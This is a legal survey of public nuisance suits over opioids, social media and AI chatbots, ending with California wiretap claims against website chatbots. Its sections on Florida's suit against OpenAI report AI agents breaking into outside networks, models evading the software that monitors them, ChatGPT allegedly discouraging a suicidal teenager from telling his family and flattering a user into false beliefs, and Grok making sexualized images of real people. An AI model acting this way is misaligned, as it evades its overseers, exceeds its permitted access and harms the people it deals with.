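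The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021. It held that the state's nuisance law, which had traditionally covered crimes and property conflicts, did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. Like the Rhode Island court, it found that the manufacturer had not interfered with a public right and did not control the pills after they were sold. It also worried that a manufacturer could be liable forever for goods it had sold.

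In Ohio, a statute defeated the claim. A jury found in 2021 that the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had created a nuisance in two counties, and Judge Polster ordered them to pay about $650 million over fifteen years. The federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed the claim, and in December 2024 the Ohio court answered that the state's Product Liability Act had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. In 2002 the same court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for nuisance, and the legislature later amended the Act to prevent such suits.

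Other opioid cases went better for the plaintiffs. In 2022 a federal judge found Walgreens liable for a nuisance in San Francisco because its pharmacists had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks, and the company settled for $230 million. Distributors won a trial in West Virginia that year, but a federal appeals court revived the case in 2025, concluding that state law allows a judge to make a defendant pay to repair the harm to the public.

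Most of the money came from settlements that companies reached while these appeals were pending. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion. Other manufacturers and the big pharmacy chains later settled too, bringing the total above $50 billion. The lawyers had learned from the tobacco litigation, so the $26 billion agreement requires governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on addressing the effects of opioids.

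### Juul

School districts became major nuisance plaintiffs by suing Juul, whose sweet-flavored e-cigarettes were popular with teenagers. The districts said they had to pay for counselors, vapor detectors and supervision. In 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed such claims to proceed. In December 2022 Juul settled with school districts, local governments and thousands of individual users for a reported $1.7 billion. No appeals court had yet ruled on whether a school's extra costs could support a nuisance claim.

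The states' cases against Juul were largely consumer protection cases, which are about deceptive or unfair selling and, unlike public nuisance cases, do not require interference with a public right. In 2022, 34 states and territories settled for $438.5 million after investigating how the company had marketed its products to young people. Six more states and the District of Columbia settled for $462 million in 2023. The social media cases are also divided between consumer protection and public nuisance claims.

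### School districts against social media companies

The school districts' social media lawsuits are before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. By October 2024 the districts were suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for negligence and public nuisance under the laws of nineteen states, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* (2024). The districts say that addictive apps forced them to spend money on discipline and mental health care. In November the judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed part of the nuisance claims and let the rest go forward.

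Gonzalez Rogers chose six cases as bellwethers, test trials that help both sides estimate what the others are worth. The first came from Breathitt County, Kentucky, a poor district with six schools. Her *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, issued after a hearing in January 2026, left both the negligence and the nuisance claims for a jury. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reported the superintendent's estimate that social media problems took up about a fifth of his working time. A former high school principal said they took at least half of her two assistants' time.

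The companies settled with Breathitt in May, the month before the trial, for a reported $27 million. According to K-12 Dive, that was more than the district's $22 million budget for fiscal year 2025. Ortutay reported in *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026) that the settlement covers only Breathitt, among about 1,200 school district cases. If every district received the same amount, the companies would owe about $32 billion. That is a poor forecast, because a company will pay extra to avoid a first verdict, but it does explain why a nuisance claim that no appeals court has approved can still frighten a very rich defendant.

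The next two trials, for Tucson, Arizona, and Charleston, South Carolina, are set for February 8, 2027. Nobody can say how much of the $27 million was for nuisance, because a jury could have awarded money for negligence and rejected the nuisance claim.

The only social media addiction verdict for an individual was not based on public nuisance. It came from a separate group of more than 3,000 cases in California's state courts, where a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman known as K.G.M. The companies were ordered to pay $6 million. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta is appealing. Companies have since settled several of these cases just before or during trial. In Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*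 (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, says the companies have decent defenses, especially on whether a specific feature caused the harm, but do not want to test them before juries.

### New Mexico v. Meta

A New Mexico court is the only one to have decided a nuisance claim against a social media company after a full trial. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 for public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. Judge Biedscheid split the trial so that evidence about statewide harm would not confuse the jury.

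The jury decided the consumer protection claims in March 2026, finding that Meta had misled people about the risks to young users and had committed 75,000 violations. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, that came to $375 million. The count depended on how many people under 18 had used the apps but would not have if they had been properly informed.

Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim himself for three weeks in May. The state asked for $3.7 billion, as Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. Shortly before the hearing, Meta said it might shut down its services in New Mexico, according to Good Morning America. On August 6, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into an abatement fund.

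Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to limit the remedy, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop and clean up its emissions, but not to close or make something else. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it to find Meta liable, treating the apps as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

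Biedscheid also used the comparison to address the public right. Meta said that its apps were private services and that any injuries were private too. Biedscheid answered that the harm spread beyond the apps, into classrooms, emergency rooms and police work. He cited a 1940 New Mexico decision on unskilled medical practice to show that a nuisance does not need a connection to land. His answer on the public right is the most vulnerable part of the ruling. Nearly every widespread injury burdens schools or hospitals, including the lead poisoning that Rhode Island's judges called private. If that burden is enough to establish a public right, the distinction between a public right and many private ones will rarely matter.

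The state relied on population statistics to prove causation. One of its experts estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, the share was 21 percent. Meta's experts answered that research had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had considered the evidence as a whole. The estimates covered all social media, and he acknowledged that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram. He still held Meta responsible, because school officials had testified that Instagram caused most of their problems and because Meta did not have to be the only cause.

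He did not discuss whether Meta controlled the source of the harm, the issue on which Rhode Island and Oklahoma lost. A social media company would probably lose on that issue anyway. Sherwin-Williams could not take back the paint it had sold, but Meta operates Instagram every day and can change it quickly. In this respect, platforms fit the old law better than pills or paint do, since an app is more like a working factory than a product the factory has sold.

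Meta's other defense was Section 230. Biedscheid rejected it because the state's claim concerned the design of the apps rather than what users posted. He followed decisions from other courts, including a 2025 ruling by Nevada's highest court that let a similar case against TikTok proceed.

### What the judge ordered and what he refused

The $567 million fund is much smaller than the $3.7 billion the state wanted. The state's expert proposed a fifteen-year program, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harm that did not yet exist. He also refused to fund new clinics and reduced the total because other companies share the blame. If the state had planned to spend evenly over the fifteen years, five years would have come to about $1.2 billion, and the other two deductions removed about half of that. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million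 is for screening children. Biedscheid based the reduction for other companies' share on fairness, but it fits poorly with *ConAgra*, which he cited for the rule that a company can be liable for a nuisance it only helped to create.

He also ordered Meta to change its apps for users under 18 in New Mexico. It must stop most push notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes unless a parent agrees to show it, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day. It must also prevent adult strangers from messaging children and stop its chatbots from having sexual or romantic conversations with them.

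But he did not restrict the features that the state had criticized most. He agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations encourage compulsive use, but they also determine how users see other people's posts, so an order against them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also thought restricting Meta alone would damage it unfairly, because its competitors use the same features and were not in court. He said rules on such features had to come from the legislative or executive branch. He reached a similar conclusion on stricter age checks, which federal children's privacy law also limits, and noted that the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia had acted through their parliaments.

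Meta said it would appeal, according to Source NM, and the attorney general expected the appeal to take months or years. The five-year period for the changes to the apps will not run during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The New Mexico Department of Justice describes the result as a judgment of $942 million, but an appeal could end differently for its two parts. The $375 million penalty rests on a statute with a fixed maximum per violation, while the $567 million rests on a reading of the common law that no appeals court in the state has considered. Biedscheid used the jury's findings as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable, though he said he would have reached the same conclusion without them.

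Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so it earns even the combined sum in about six days. Investors seemed to shrug it off, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

### The states' settlement

The largest social media payment came from consumer protection claims rather than nuisance. In August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 51 states and territories. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and up to $17.1 billion in all, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The states accused Meta of hiding the addictive design of its apps and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Several attorneys general called the deal one of the largest state consumer protection settlements in history, according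 to Arundel's *3 things districts need to know* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers has approved it for the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Consumer protection law lets states seek enormous sums by multiplying a fixed penalty by the number of users. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible. Even a tiny fraction of that amount, however, would exceed any court award for a nuisance. The suits by school districts and individuals continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

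### The argument over limits

Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, thinks public nuisance should not be a tort at all. In *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011), he argues that it exists to protect the community's rights through public officials, and that the Restatement was wrong to present it as an ordinary tort with an open-ended standard. In his view, a judge who decides what is unreasonable for a whole population is doing a legislature's work. Donald Gifford of the University of Maryland had already objected to the product cases. In *Public Nuisance as a Mass Products Liability Tort* (2003), he argued that the doctrine had never covered making and selling goods, that manufacturers do not control what they have sold, and that attorneys general were using the courts to regulate whole industries. The American Law Institute has moved toward this view, excluding most product claims in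 a 2020 volume of its newer Restatement and calling public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for them.

Leslie Kendrick of the University of Virginia defends the doctrine, with reservations, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023). She points out that it has always been broad and repeatedly changed, and she sees these lawsuits as a second-best response when regulation has failed. David Dana of Northwestern University argues in *Public Nuisance Law When Politics Fails* (2022) that judges should be more willing to act where the political process has not dealt with a serious harm.

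The outcomes on appeal weaken part of the critics' case. Before 2026, the three largest judgments in the lead paint and opioid cases were $1.15 billion in California, $650 million for the Ohio counties and $465 million in Oklahoma, about $2.27 billion in total. The defendants ultimately paid $305 million, or 13 percent. Judges found limits in the doctrine, and in Ohio the legislature imposed one. Dana's argument is weakest in Ohio, because the legislature had considered such lawsuits and decided against them.

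The critics have a stronger case about settlements. Companies paid more than $50 billion in opioid settlements while the main legal question was still open, and some of them might have won on appeal. Differences between states add to the pressure to settle. A company sued by 1,200 school districts under the laws of nineteen states cannot tell which courts will follow California and which will follow Rhode Island, so it has to allow for the worst of them. In such cases the vague standard gives plaintiffs bargaining power that no judge reviews.

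The defenders' claim that nuisance works where regulation has failed fits some of the cases. Nobody had paid to clean the lead out of old houses, and some California communities now have money for it. Opioid regulators had missed or tolerated years of suspicious orders. But the money arrived long after most of the damage, and a court cannot replace earlier regulation. Biedscheid made a good deal of policy when he set the hours for notifications and a monthly limit on use, yet he would not order changes to the features he thought caused much of the harm, partly because the case involved only one company.

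The states' settlement addressed that problem in a way his order could not. About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit for young users, and together paying as much as Meta. A judge in a nuisance case has no power over companies that nobody has sued, but Meta could agree to a payment that depends on what its competitors do.

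## Public nuisance claims against AI companies

A company that runs a chatbot can change it at any time, as Meta can change Instagram, whereas a paint maker cannot change paint it has already sold. On the question of control, the chatbot company should therefore be easier to sue for nuisance. The leading test is Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI. The nuisance claim, Count X, takes up about two pages of the 83-page complaint, but the state's boldest request depends on it more than on anything else. That request is for an order to stop OpenAI from building new models.

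### What Florida alleges

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. Five are ordinary tort claims: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The tenth is public nuisance.

The Florida Attorney General describes some incidents in which ChatGPT users were harmed and others in which users harmed someone else. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself after long conversations in which, the state says, ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans. Allan Brooks, who never finished high school, spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurance that he had broken modern cryptography, and paid for a subscription to continue. Phoenix Ikner killed two people and injured six at Florida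 State University in April 2025. The state alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions about when the student union was busiest and, minutes before he opened fire, about his gun. State prosecutors read his chat logs and opened a criminal investigation before the civil suit, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

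Florida blames these events partly on rushed safety testing. It alleges that OpenAI cut testing of GPT-4o, the model Raine and Brooks used, from months to one week so that it could launch a day before Google released a competing model. OpenAI later admitted that an update had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### Count X

Florida alleges no new facts in Count X, its nuisance claim. It claims that the conduct alleged in the first nine counts, taken together, is the nuisance, so Count X would be hard to win if all the others failed.

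The state relies on common law and on sections 60.05 and 823.01 of the Florida Statutes. Section 823.01, a criminal provision that dates to the nineteenth century, makes it a misdemeanor to maintain a nuisance that annoys the community, injures the health of citizens in general or corrupts public morals. Section 60.05 lets the attorney general sue to stop a nuisance and lets a judge grant a temporary injunction without a bond, the security a plaintiff normally posts in case the order turns out to be wrong.

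Section 60.05 covers only the nuisances defined in section 823.05, which are mostly places, such as brothels, illegal gambling houses, and any building, booth or tent that annoys the community or harms its health. This is a drawback for Florida because ChatGPT is not a physical place. The definition also covers any place where people break state law, and Florida could argue that a website is such a place. Florida's common-law claim avoids this problem.

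Florida defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Read literally, this would cover minor annoyances such as leaf-blower noise. The Restatement requires an unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common. Florida tries to supply both elements later in the count, alleging that OpenAI acted unreasonably by offering ChatGPT without proper care or warnings, and that the public rights at stake are to "public health, safety, and peace".

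Florida wants a permanent injunction and money for the "severe economic costs" it says the nuisance has imposed on the state. It gives no figure and no plan for spending the money. In New Mexico, the attorney general's expert had designed a fifteen-year program before the judge considered what Meta should pay, and Florida will need something similar if its case reaches that stage.

Florida could recover money more easily on its consumer protection counts, because it would not have to prove a public right and a court can award up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Florida says that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 of those children as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. That is only about three days of revenue for ChatGPT, which was bringing in $2 billion a month by this spring, according to the news site Florida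 Phoenix. The Act also does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Florida can use the deaths as evidence that OpenAI's safety promises were false, but it needs the tort counts or nuisance to recover money for them.

### The detour through federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on the ground that Florida had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to Breckenridge. The federal law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. In its July 10 motion to return the case, the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). The federal judge agreed in September that the case belonged in state court.

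The detour to federal court took about three months. The state's win matters for Count X because Florida courts will now decide how far Florida nuisance law reaches. A federal judge would have had to predict how those courts would rule, and federal judges are often reluctant to extend a state's common law.

### The motion to stop new models

On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case is decided. According to Stan, the state wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes them as third-party guardrails. Four other requests concern children's data, statements about safety, ChatGPT's human-like manner, and its tendency to prolong conversations.

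Much of Florida's evidence was new. In July an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), whose office subpoenaed OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company. Florida cites that hack, an attack on RubyGems (a service from which programmers download shared code), attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI did not always know what its systems were doing.

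Florida also relies on a news report, published two days before the motion, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by evading the software meant to monitor them. That number may overstate the problem. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

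Florida's cleverest argument is that the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction. Altman had talked about slowing down, and OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The state told the court, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But the pause also gives a judge less reason to act urgently, and a company can favor rules for its whole industry without agreeing to be the only one bound. OpenAI's spokesperson made the second point, saying that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

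A Florida judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, whether money would be an adequate remedy, and whether the order would serve the public interest. The likelihood of winning depends on the legal claim behind each request. The table lists the closest counts in the June complaint for each request.

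| What Florida wants | Closest count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new models without independent guardrails | Count X (nuisance), supported by claims of poor safety testing | No count concerns models that break into other systems |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Count I (unfair practices), on missing age checks | A complete ban also blocks lawful speech |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent | Count IV (unfair practices), with federal privacy law as the standard | Florida must show that OpenAI actually knows it is collecting data from such children |
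| No misstatements about safety, reliability or accuracy | Count III (deception) | General claims such as "safe" are hard to prove false |
| No human-like manner, including first-person language | Count III (deception) | The order would dictate the wording of answers |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Count I (unfair practices), on features that promote compulsive use | A helpful follow-up question also prolongs a conversation |

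Consumer protection law can support every request except the first, because it regulates how a company deals with customers, and training a model is not a sale. Florida does allege that offering a poorly tested product is unfair, but a judge could fix that by barring OpenAI from releasing the model, without barring it from building one.

American judges in the nineteenth century treated gunpowder stored near houses as a public nuisance before any of it had exploded, because the danger itself interfered with the neighbors' safety. Florida could argue that a model capable of breaking out of its developer's test environment is dangerous in the same way. But its June complaint was about conversations with ChatGPT and did not make this argument, and most victims of the hacks it now cites were outside Florida. The state would probably have to amend the complaint to make the argument properly.

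A recent ruling weighs against the ban on minors. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier a temporary injunction against Snapchat because the Florida statute behind it, which keeps younger children off certain social media, was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce the statute while it considered the matter, which improved the state's position. But Florida has no statute that sets a minimum age for chatbots, and in the OpenAI case it is asking the judge to create a minimum age.

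The Highlands County court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

### The Grok cases

Other nuisance claims concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and some children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Florida also cites for its tests of ChatGPT, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days.

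Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January. She alleged that Grok continued to produce sexual images of her after she complained, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. Her lawyers argued that Grok was both a defective product and a public nuisance. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. A South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California the same month. In March three Tennessee teenagers filed another, alleging that someone had used an app built on Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual abuse images.

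A private person who sues for public nuisance must show an injury different in kind from the public's. This rule began with the case of a rider who fell into a trench. St. Clair can easily meet it, since the pictures were of her. She has more trouble showing that a public right was violated, because the right to control one's own image is private, and even three million violations of such rights do not amount to the violation of a public right. Privacy and product liability claims suit her facts better.

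The nuisance claim may still be useful to St. Clair because abatement could stop the practice for everyone, while damages would compensate only her. But X restricted the feature in mid-January after regulators in several countries objected, much sooner than any of the lawsuits could have achieved this.

### Public right or private injuries

Florida's nuisance claim has the same weakness as St. Clair's when it relies on harm to individual users, because courts may consider that harm private. Adam Raine's death was a terrible injury to him and his family, but Rhode Island's highest court treated each child poisoned by lead paint as a private victim, and under its reasoning any number of deaths like his would remain private injuries. Florida would have to persuade its judges to follow New Mexico instead, where the burden on schools and hospitals was enough to make the harm public.

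The shootings give the state a somewhat stronger nuisance claim. The victims at Florida State had not agreed to anyone's terms of service, and the safety of a public campus is closer to the "peace" that nuisance law has traditionally protected. But by that reasoning, almost any product used in a crime would threaten a public right.

The hacking incidents fit the old public nuisance law best. Thousands of programmers depend on RubyGems, and citizens depend on government websites, much as travelers depend on a road. If an AI agent shut one of them down, everyone who relied on it would lose a shared resource. Florida's strongest basis for claiming a public right is therefore the hacking incidents, which it first left out of its complaint and added in September.

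### Control

In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court refused to extend nuisance law to gun makers. It rejected Miami-Dade County's suit, holding that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida trial judges generally have to follow that ruling unless their own appeals court disagrees with it.

The state can distinguish *Penelas* because a gun maker has no control over a gun after selling it, whereas OpenAI generates every answer on computers that it operates. OpenAI can alter the model, block a subject or close an account during the conversation. A developer keeps this control when another company builds an app on its model, as the Tennessee teenagers say happened with Grok, provided that the requests still go through the developer's servers. Developers of models that anyone can download and run lack it, as the paint makers did, so a nuisance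 claim against them would probably fail in states that require control.

If the nuisance is the shooting, OpenAI could correctly object that it controlled the conversation with Ikner but not the gun. Florida therefore describes the nuisance as the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT, which OpenAI does control. California's courts used a similar approach when they held paint companies responsible for their advertising.

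The rogue agents involve no criminal user, but they raise the question of how much control a defendant must have to be liable. Uthmeier says that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, and a defendant might reply that nobody can be liable for what they do not control. Nuisance law does not require a defendant to predict or direct everything its technology does. A factory owner who cannot predict when a boiler will leak can still shut it down, and OpenAI showed that it has the equivalent power when it paused training.

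### Causation and crimes by users

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims in the private suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A library would not be liable for lending the shooter a map. In general, a criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen the act.

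Florida's best reply is that OpenAI foresaw this kind of misuse. The company wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when users supplied unsafe prompts. The state also stresses that ChatGPT went beyond looking things up and discussed the attacker's aims with him over a long period, which a map cannot do. Whether a particular answer made a difference still has to be decided case by case.

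A nuisance claim lets the state avoid some of those individual questions by measuring harm across the population, but the state then has to measure the benefits too. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose 3,000 Floridians who use ChatGPT are already seriously considering suicide. If their conversations with it contributed to ten deaths and prevented twenty, ten families would have a serious claim for negligence, while the state would struggle to show that ChatGPT had made public health worse.

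The studies that Florida cites do not show how much harm ChatGPT has caused. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University found that 15 percent of teenagers who used chatbots said the chatbots had encouraged risky behavior or self-harm. That finding doesn't show whether the teenagers were harmed, and it covers chatbots generally. In an MIT Media Lab study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use it more. New Mexico had an expert who estimated how many children would have been healthy without social media. Florida will need equivalent evidence about ChatGPT, which has existed only since late 2022.

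### Speech, and whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product. This is a defense to the defective design and failure to warn counts, but it could weaken OpenAI's position on Count X, the nuisance claim. The Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected the opioid nuisance claim because it concerned the sale of a lawful product, and the American Law Institute has excluded most product claims from nuisance for similar reasons. If ChatGPT is a service, those objections are much weaker. Florida is also inconsistent, as plaintiffs may be when pleading alternative claims. It calls ChatGPT a product in the strict liability counts and an online service in the children's privacy count.

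The First Amendment is the harder obstacle. Judge Biedscheid declined to order changes to the features that determine how Instagram users see other people's posts, partly because of Section 230, which should protect OpenAI less. But ChatGPT's answers consist entirely of words, so an order to change them is more obviously an order about speech.

The seriousness of the First Amendment problem depends on the order requested. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so a judge could stop OpenAI from misstating ChatGPT's safety. An order against first-person language is much harder to defend. Florida says the word "I" deceives users into thinking they are talking to a person or a conscious machine. Most adults who open ChatGPT know it is software, and a notice saying so would address the deception without changing every answer.

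### Supervising a model in use worldwide

Because OpenAI does not build a separate model for Florida, an order from a Highlands County judge to stop developing new models would in effect apply to users in every state and country, including those whose governments want the models. Judge Biedscheid, by contrast, limited his changes to people under 18 in New Mexico.

Even an order that broad might not reduce the danger. In a private suit in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that barring it from operating in the state would not remedy the future harms that the plaintiff feared from AI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The argument has some force in Florida too, because other companies would go on building models, and a model that another developer loses control of can break into a computer in Florida just as easily. Florida, unlike a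 private citizen, can sue without showing a personal injury, but it must show that the order would reduce the danger.

The judge would also have to define what counts as an independent guardrail, who is independent enough to provide one and how dangerous a model must be before the order applies. These are technical decisions, and the judge would have to keep revisiting them as new models come out. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, whereas New Mexico's case against Meta took 32 months from the complaint to the order. A judge could appoint an expert monitor, as courts have done for prisons and schools, but the monitor would need access to OpenAI's most closely guarded systems and the authority to stop work on them.

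A Florida court could realistically supervise only the requests limited to Florida, such as parental consent for young children, age checks and accurate warnings. OpenAI can apply these by account and location, and an investigator can check compliance by opening a test account. These are also the requests for which Florida needs nuisance law least. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* welcomes the suit, stating that "No law has an AI exemption", and lists consumer protection, data privacy and data security law as examples.

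## A 1967 wiretapping law and website chatbots

California's wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, dates from 1967, when legislators were worried about telephone taps. It lets the victim of an illegal interception sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a public right or any financial loss. Since 2022 many plaintiffs have used it against companies that record what visitors do on their websites, and more recently against the makers of AI phone agents and meeting note-takers. Because the Act is a statute, these cases depend on what its words cover.

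### What the law prohibits

The Act is part of California's Penal Code, so breaking it is a crime, but victims can also sue. Most AI cases use two of its original provisions.

Section 631 covers wiretapping and has four parts. The first prohibits connecting to a telephone or telegraph line without authorization. The second prohibits reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, while it is in transit, unless everyone in the conversation has consented. The third prohibits using information obtained in either of these ways, and the fourth prohibits helping someone else do any of this. A customer can therefore sue both the shop that let an outside company listen in and the outside company.

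Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if one of the people in it reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

The federal wiretap statute is less useful to plaintiffs because one party's consent usually makes an interception legal. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the plaintiff had sued only under the federal statute.

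### Five thousand dollars per violation

Section 637.2 lets a victim recover $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, even if there was no loss. Few people could prove a loss from a chat tool recording their question about a refund, so hardly anyone would sue without the fixed sum. It also exposes businesses to liability unrelated to any harm.

Suppose an AI agent answers the telephone at a pizza shop, taking 100 calls a day without telling callers that an outside company is recording them. In a year, it would take 36,500 calls, and the possible damages would be $182.5 million. At $30 an order, the shop's sales from those calls would be about $1.1 million. Few owners would risk a trial with damages that large, even with a good defense.

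Small claims create the same pressure. In May 2026, Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar panel company, learned that someone was suing the company for more than $35,000 over its website (Ortiz, 2026, *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*). That amount equals the damages for roughly seven violations.

### From telephones to websites

Judges had applied the Act to the internet well before the current wave of suits. In a 2013 case over Google's scanning of emails, a federal judge held that only the first part of section 631 was limited to telephone and telegraph lines. By 2021 plaintiffs were suing companies such as Noom, Lululemon and Nike over session replay, software that records a visitor's clicks, scrolling and typing so the company can play the visit back.

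The turning point was *Javier v. Assurance IQ* in May 2022. Javier had requested an insurance quote on a website that was recording his visit, and agreed to its privacy policy only at the end. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that section 631 applies to internet communications and requires consent in advance. The ruling was unpublished, so it did not bind other judges, but plaintiffs' lawyers learned from it that a privacy policy accepted late was no defense. Plaintiffs then sued Home Depot, Hot Topic, American Eagle, Keurig and many others over their chat windows.

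Lawyers then found an even easier claim. In 2015 California had prohibited the use of a pen register, a device that logs the numbers a telephone dials, without a court order. The legislature wanted to give police and judges rules for using these devices, but its definition covers any "device or process" that records addressing information. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge held that this could include software that identifies and tracks users. Plaintiffs began to argue that any website that passed visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, to an advertising company was using a pen register.

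No reliable count of suits per year exists. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group that sponsored a bill to limit the Act, says the number of lawsuits rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. If both figures are running totals, plaintiffs were filing about 190 suits a month. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators, quotes the figures without endorsing them. The committee agrees that lawsuits have surged and that pen register claims make up most of the increase. The sponsor also described a Los Angeles lawyer who targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of one plaintiff, another lawyer, who had only visited their websites.

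### Tool or third party

Two older California cases determine who can be an eavesdropper. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and played the tape to others. The court held that he had not violated section 631, because each party to a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the Act, since he did not know about the "unannounced second auditor".

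A business that uses its own software to record its customers is like the man in *Rogers*. But most businesses buy chat and phone software from a vendor, whose computers receive the conversation. The vendor could count as a tool of the business, like a tape recorder, or as a third party listening in.

Under the extension test, the vendor counts as part of the business unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which FullStory supplied the session replay software. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, but the plaintiffs did not allege that it used them for its own purposes, so the judge treated FullStory like a tape recorder.

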